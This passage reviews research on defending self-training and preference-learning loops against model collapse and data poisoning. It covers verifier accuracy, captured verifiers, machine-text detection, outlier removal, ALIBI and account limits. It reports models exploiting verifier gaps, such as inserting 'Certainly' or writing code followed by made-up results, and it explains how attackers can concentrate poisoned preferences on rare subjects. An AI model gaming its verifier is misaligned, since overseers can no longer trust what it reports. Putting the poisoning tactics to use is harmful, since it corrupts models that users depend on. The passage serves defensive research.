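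The final squared error is therefore Δ², where Δ is the distance between θ_c and the true rule. In the long run, verification helps only if Δ² is smaller than the first model's expected squared error. With eight independent features of variance 1, noise of variance 1 and 100 real examples, that error is about 0.09, so Δ must be below about 0.3. With 10,000 real examples, Δ must be below about 0.03, so a verifier that improves a model trained on 100 examples can make one trained on 10,000 worse.

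Yi and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic for each digit. Their best model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. But the best verifier was trained on all 60,000 real digits, so the generator still depended indirectly on plentiful real data. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or began to get worse.

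In a test on news summaries, the verifier compared each synthetic summary with a human-written one, and the developer kept the best eighth. Scores rose at first and levelled off within 15 rounds. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports a similar slowdown where checking answers takes no effort. The second round's gain was about a quarter of the first round's on easier problems and about half on harder ones.

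### How accurate the verifier must be

A verifier can be useful because a model often produces good answers that it cannot pick out itself. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth in 20% of cases. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19%.

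For a classifier with two possible labels, Feng and colleagues derive how good the verifier has to be. Let p be the fraction of synthetic labels that are wrong, and let a_c and a_w be the fractions of correct and wrong labels that the verifier accepts. With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

1/(1 + a_w/a_c),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. At this threshold, the accepted set contains equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can cope with up to 75% wrong labels, while random selection copes with only 50%.

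These acceptance rates are averages. If the same verifier accepts 90% of wrong labels on one obscure subject, its threshold for that subject is only 50%. An attacker who concentrates on that subject could succeed even though the verifier looks reliable overall.

The eigenvalue network needed less accuracy than the theorem suggests. Without a verifier, new networks trained on up to 10 million synthetic answers did worse than the original, which had learned from 200,000 real examples. With a verifier that accepted all correct answers, the new network overtook the original once the threshold reached about 0.65. At that point, the verifier could let through roughly half of the wrong answers, and only about a third of the accepted answers were correct. This is probably because wrong numbers are scattered around the truth and partly cancel, whereas wrong labels in a two-way choice all match.

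More filtered data does not always help. In simulations with a weak verifier, Feng and colleagues got better results from about 10,000 accepted examples than from larger sets, because adding data reduced the verifier's random errors but not its systematic ones.

A more capable model is also not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had a Llama-2 model write news summaries and a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries, select among them. This worked about as well as random selection. Letting Llama-2 select among its own summaries worked better, and comparing them with human-written summaries worked best. A developer therefore has to measure how often a verifier accepts good and bad outputs from the specific model that generates the data.

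*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) examines models that learn to write code from their own output after a verifier filters it. It swaps verifiers while keeping the training method fixed, and finds that the differences in results come from the verifier's precision, the fraction of accepted items that are correct.

A verifier can protect against a targeted attack even if it is fairly inaccurate, but it has no effect on a false claim it does not recognise. In the rare-type example, where a third of the data is real, four outputs are on display and 20% of choices are hostile, a false claim rises from 0.1% to about 9% of outputs without a verifier. If a verifier rejects one in ten of the items containing the claim, and the developer replaces them, the claim settles below 1%. If it rejects half, the claim settles at about 0.07%, which is below its share of the real data.

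### A biased or captured verifier

In Yi and colleagues' loop, the true rule has no influence after the first round. The current model generates the synthetic labels and the verifier decides which to keep, so an attacker who shifts the verifier's centre eventually shifts the model by the same amount. Wei and Zhang's attack on CIFAR-10 worked similarly, because the poisoned reward model selected every synthetic image.

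Real data limits the damage from a captured verifier. Suppose a share s of the training data is synthetic, and filtering alone would shrink the model's distance from θ_c to a fraction ρ of its previous value each round. With unlimited samples, a simple extension of the regression model then gives a final distance from the truth of

Δ · s(1−ρ)/(1−sρ).

With half synthetic data, the model settles 17% of the way towards the captured verifier's centre if ρ is 0.8, and 44% of the way if ρ is 0.2. It can never move more than a fraction s of the way, which is half in this case. Strictness now affects the end point as well as the speed, so a stricter verifier does more harm once an attacker controls it.

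Small, consistent gaps in a verifier can be more harmful than frequent random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using reinforcement learning that rewarded any answer the verifier accepted. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. Consistently rejecting correct answers in certain formats had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid those formats.

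The outcome was worse when the verifier consistently accepted some kinds of wrong answer. When it accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began using it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code followed by made-up results, and performance collapsed almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, so its average error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. The models learned to exploit these gaps without an attacker.

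A developer who measures progress with the same verifier may not notice the damage. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used one model to check another's answers to school mathematics problems, then retrained the second model on corrected versions of the rejected answers. Measured by the verifier, the share of answers delivered to users that were wrong stayed at about 3%. The true share varied between 14% and 32%, and retraining made the model worse. This was a single training run, but the gap was much larger than the researchers would expect from chance.

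Verifiers that catch more errors also cost more to run. Rajput and colleagues found that, on harder problems, a cheap verifier accepted 42% of wrong answers, while two stronger ones accepted 5% to 9%. But one of the stronger verifiers rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have discarded about 15% of the correct ones.

### Detecting machine-written text

Another way to lower λ is to find synthetic text and remove it or give it less weight. This mainly helps with web text that a developer believes to be human. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector on human text from ten domains and the output of 27 language models. It correctly classified 94.8% of texts similar to its training data, but only 86.1% when the subjects and the generating model were new to it.

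They then used the detector in a loop with two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Each round started from the original pretrained model and drew training items from a mix of human and synthetic text, favouring items that looked human. Over nine rounds, this prevented the decline that occurred without the detector. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, final perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower with the detector than without it, depending on the model and sampling method.

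The detector gave better results than a perfect filter that removed all synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic items can be useful. But some of the gain may come from longer training, since their method drew 1.5 items for every item in the mixed pool.

A detector with 86% accuracy could still remove most of the synthetic text from a web crawl. Suppose 24% of the crawl is synthetic and the detector errs equally often on both kinds of text. Removing everything it flags would reduce the synthetic share to about 5%, but would also discard 14% of the human text. The detector would probably flag repetitive human writing more often, so the discarded human text would not be a random sample.

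*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections of text by how far their statistics are from those of a clean sample. The score combines the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical collections. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample reduced the false alarm rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains.

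These tests were very small, and most of the supposedly human text came from templates. Across four generators, the score ranked a random synthetic document as more suspicious than a random human one 82% to 96% of the time. For three of the generators, these figures exclude the one scoring model from the same family as the generator. In a collection that was 70% synthetic, deleting the most suspicious 75% removed some of the facts that the model was supposed to learn. This test could not show any benefit from filtering, because the model had learned nearly all the facts from the unfiltered collection.

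Running the three language models took about 3,700 to 7,000 CPU-hours per billion tokens. Myakala and colleagues did not measure the running time on GPUs, which would be faster.

Neither method detects hostile selection. Honest and hostile users both choose genuine model outputs, and a service that retrains on users' choices already knows that these outputs are synthetic. Removing them all would stop the attack but also end any benefit from honest curation. Myakala and colleagues state that they assume no adversary, and Drayson and colleagues did not test against one. A method that favours human-looking text might even help attackers who pick the most human-looking of the outputs that serve their purpose.

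### Removing suspicious preferences

To lower φ, a developer has to find hostile choices among honest ones. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) tests several ways to find them. The attacker reverses selected comparisons to make a reward model favour or reject a chosen outcome. In a product recommendation dataset, the attack succeeded in 60% to 70% of attempts when 1% of comparisons were reversed, and in every attempt when 5% were. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly.

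One defence removes comparisons with unusual internal representations. Another trains a first model, removes the comparisons it predicts worst, and trains again. The second defence had an unrealistic advantage because it removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had reversed, and a real developer would not know that number. Still, neither defence had much effect in most settings. When researchers poisoned 0.3% of the comparisons used to make a language model safer, no defence they tried made a significant difference.

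The poisoned comparisons are hard to find because each is a plausible opinion about two ordinary outputs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that detection was ineffective against them, but that training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack. If a developer has to split one dataset to do this, each model learns from fewer examples.

Wei and Zhang object that removing outliers can also remove the genuine preferences of minorities. Suppose 10% of users have an unusual but honest taste, and another 2% are attackers who make the same choices. A filter that removes all such choices discards five honest ones for every hostile one, and the next model serves the minority worse.

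Their attack also includes a penalty that keeps the hostile reward close to the honest one, but they did not test whether the penalty hides the attack from an outlier detector. Researchers have tested a filter against rigged votes on leaderboards, and it removed less than half of the gain from those votes.

The stability theorem by Zhao and colleagues partly addresses this. If the real share is above 1−1/K, a small change in the reward can change the final model only slightly. A detector that forces attackers to stay close to the honest reward would therefore limit the damage even if it never caught them. But the theorem applies only if the change in reward is small for every output. Wei and Zhang's penalty limits only the average difference, so an attacker could still make a large change on a rare subject.

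### Learning from partly false labels

A developer can also keep all the choices and train in a way that allows for some of them to be false. If a known fraction φ of comparisons is reversed at random, the correction is simple. An output that honest users prefer with probability v wins a fraction

w = (1−2φ)v + φ

of the recorded comparisons, so the developer can calculate v = (w−φ)/(1−2φ). With φ = 20%, a true preference of 60% appears as 56%, and the formula restores it to 60%.

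An attacker who chooses which comparisons to reverse breaks this method. If hostile choices are 1% of the total but half of those on one subject, correcting for 1% noise changes almost nothing on that subject. Even a developer who knew the true rate for that subject could not recover the honest preference, because at φ = 50% every pair appears evenly matched and the formula divides by zero.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* tests a method called ALIBI, which adds noise to the labels so that no single label has much influence, then uses Bayesian statistics to compensate for the noise. It does not assume that label errors are random. In the recommendation data with 10% of comparisons reversed, ALIBI reduced the success rate of attacks that promote a product from 100% to about 60%, and that of attacks that demote a product to about 40%. It also helped in two of three simulated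 robot tasks, but had no effect in the language-model test. The added noise also makes honest labels less informative.

These experiments used carefully targeted attacks, which are a harder test than random noise. However, the researchers reused their strongest existing attacks without redesigning them to defeat each defence. They also trained each reward model only once, so the results do not show whether a partial defence would keep working in a retraining loop.

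### Limits on single accounts

Poisoning takes less effort if a few people supply much of the data. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* cites a public safety dataset with about 330,000 question-answer pairs from 70 annotators, where four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of the data. It recommends having many annotators each label a small part, but does not test this.

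On a public service, a developer could limit how many choices from each account enter training. If a training set contains a million choices and each account can contribute at most ten, an attacker needs 20,000 accounts to control 20% of it. But an attacker needs only about 1,000 accounts to match the number of honest choices on a subject that accounts for 1% of the data. Limiting each account to one choice per subject would raise that to about 10,000. Such limits discard data from active honest users, and their effectiveness depends on how well the service prevents people from opening many accounts.

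The same work suggests collecting several responses to each query and using the majority. If 20% of voters are hostile and always vote against the honest ones, a random panel of five reaches the hostile result about 6% of the time. An honest minority of 20% loses influence in the same way, so Wei and Zhang's objection applies here too. If attackers make up 60% of the voters on one subject, majority voting increases their share of the results to 68%. Majority voting also requires five times as many responses for each training example.

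Lowering φ, the hostile share, may not reduce the harm proportionally. *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preferences and the effect of an attack on language models.

The table lists what each protection lowers. It includes a limit on the number of outputs shown at once because this is the only protection that lowers K, although none of these studies tests it as a defence.

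| Protection | Quantity lowered | Test against an adaptive attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verifier | λ, for outputs it recognises as bad | None | An accurate verifier, and some lost good outputs |
| Detection of machine-written text | λ, including synthetic text in "real" data | None | Lost human text and computing time |
| Removal of outliers | φ, if hostile choices look unusual | Chosen reversals, not redesigned for the filter | Lost minority preferences |
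| ALIBI | The effect of φ, not φ itself | Chosen reversals, not redesigned for the method | Less informative honest labels |
| Account limits | φ | None | Lost data from active users |
| Majority votes | φ, where attackers are a minority | None | More responses and weaker minority preferences |
| Fewer outputs on display | K | None | Slower improvement from honest choices |

Showing users two outputs instead of four could greatly weaken the attack. In the rare-type example, where a third of the data is real and 20% of choices are hostile, the false claim would settle at about 0.17% of outputs instead of 9%, though honest users would also lose influence.
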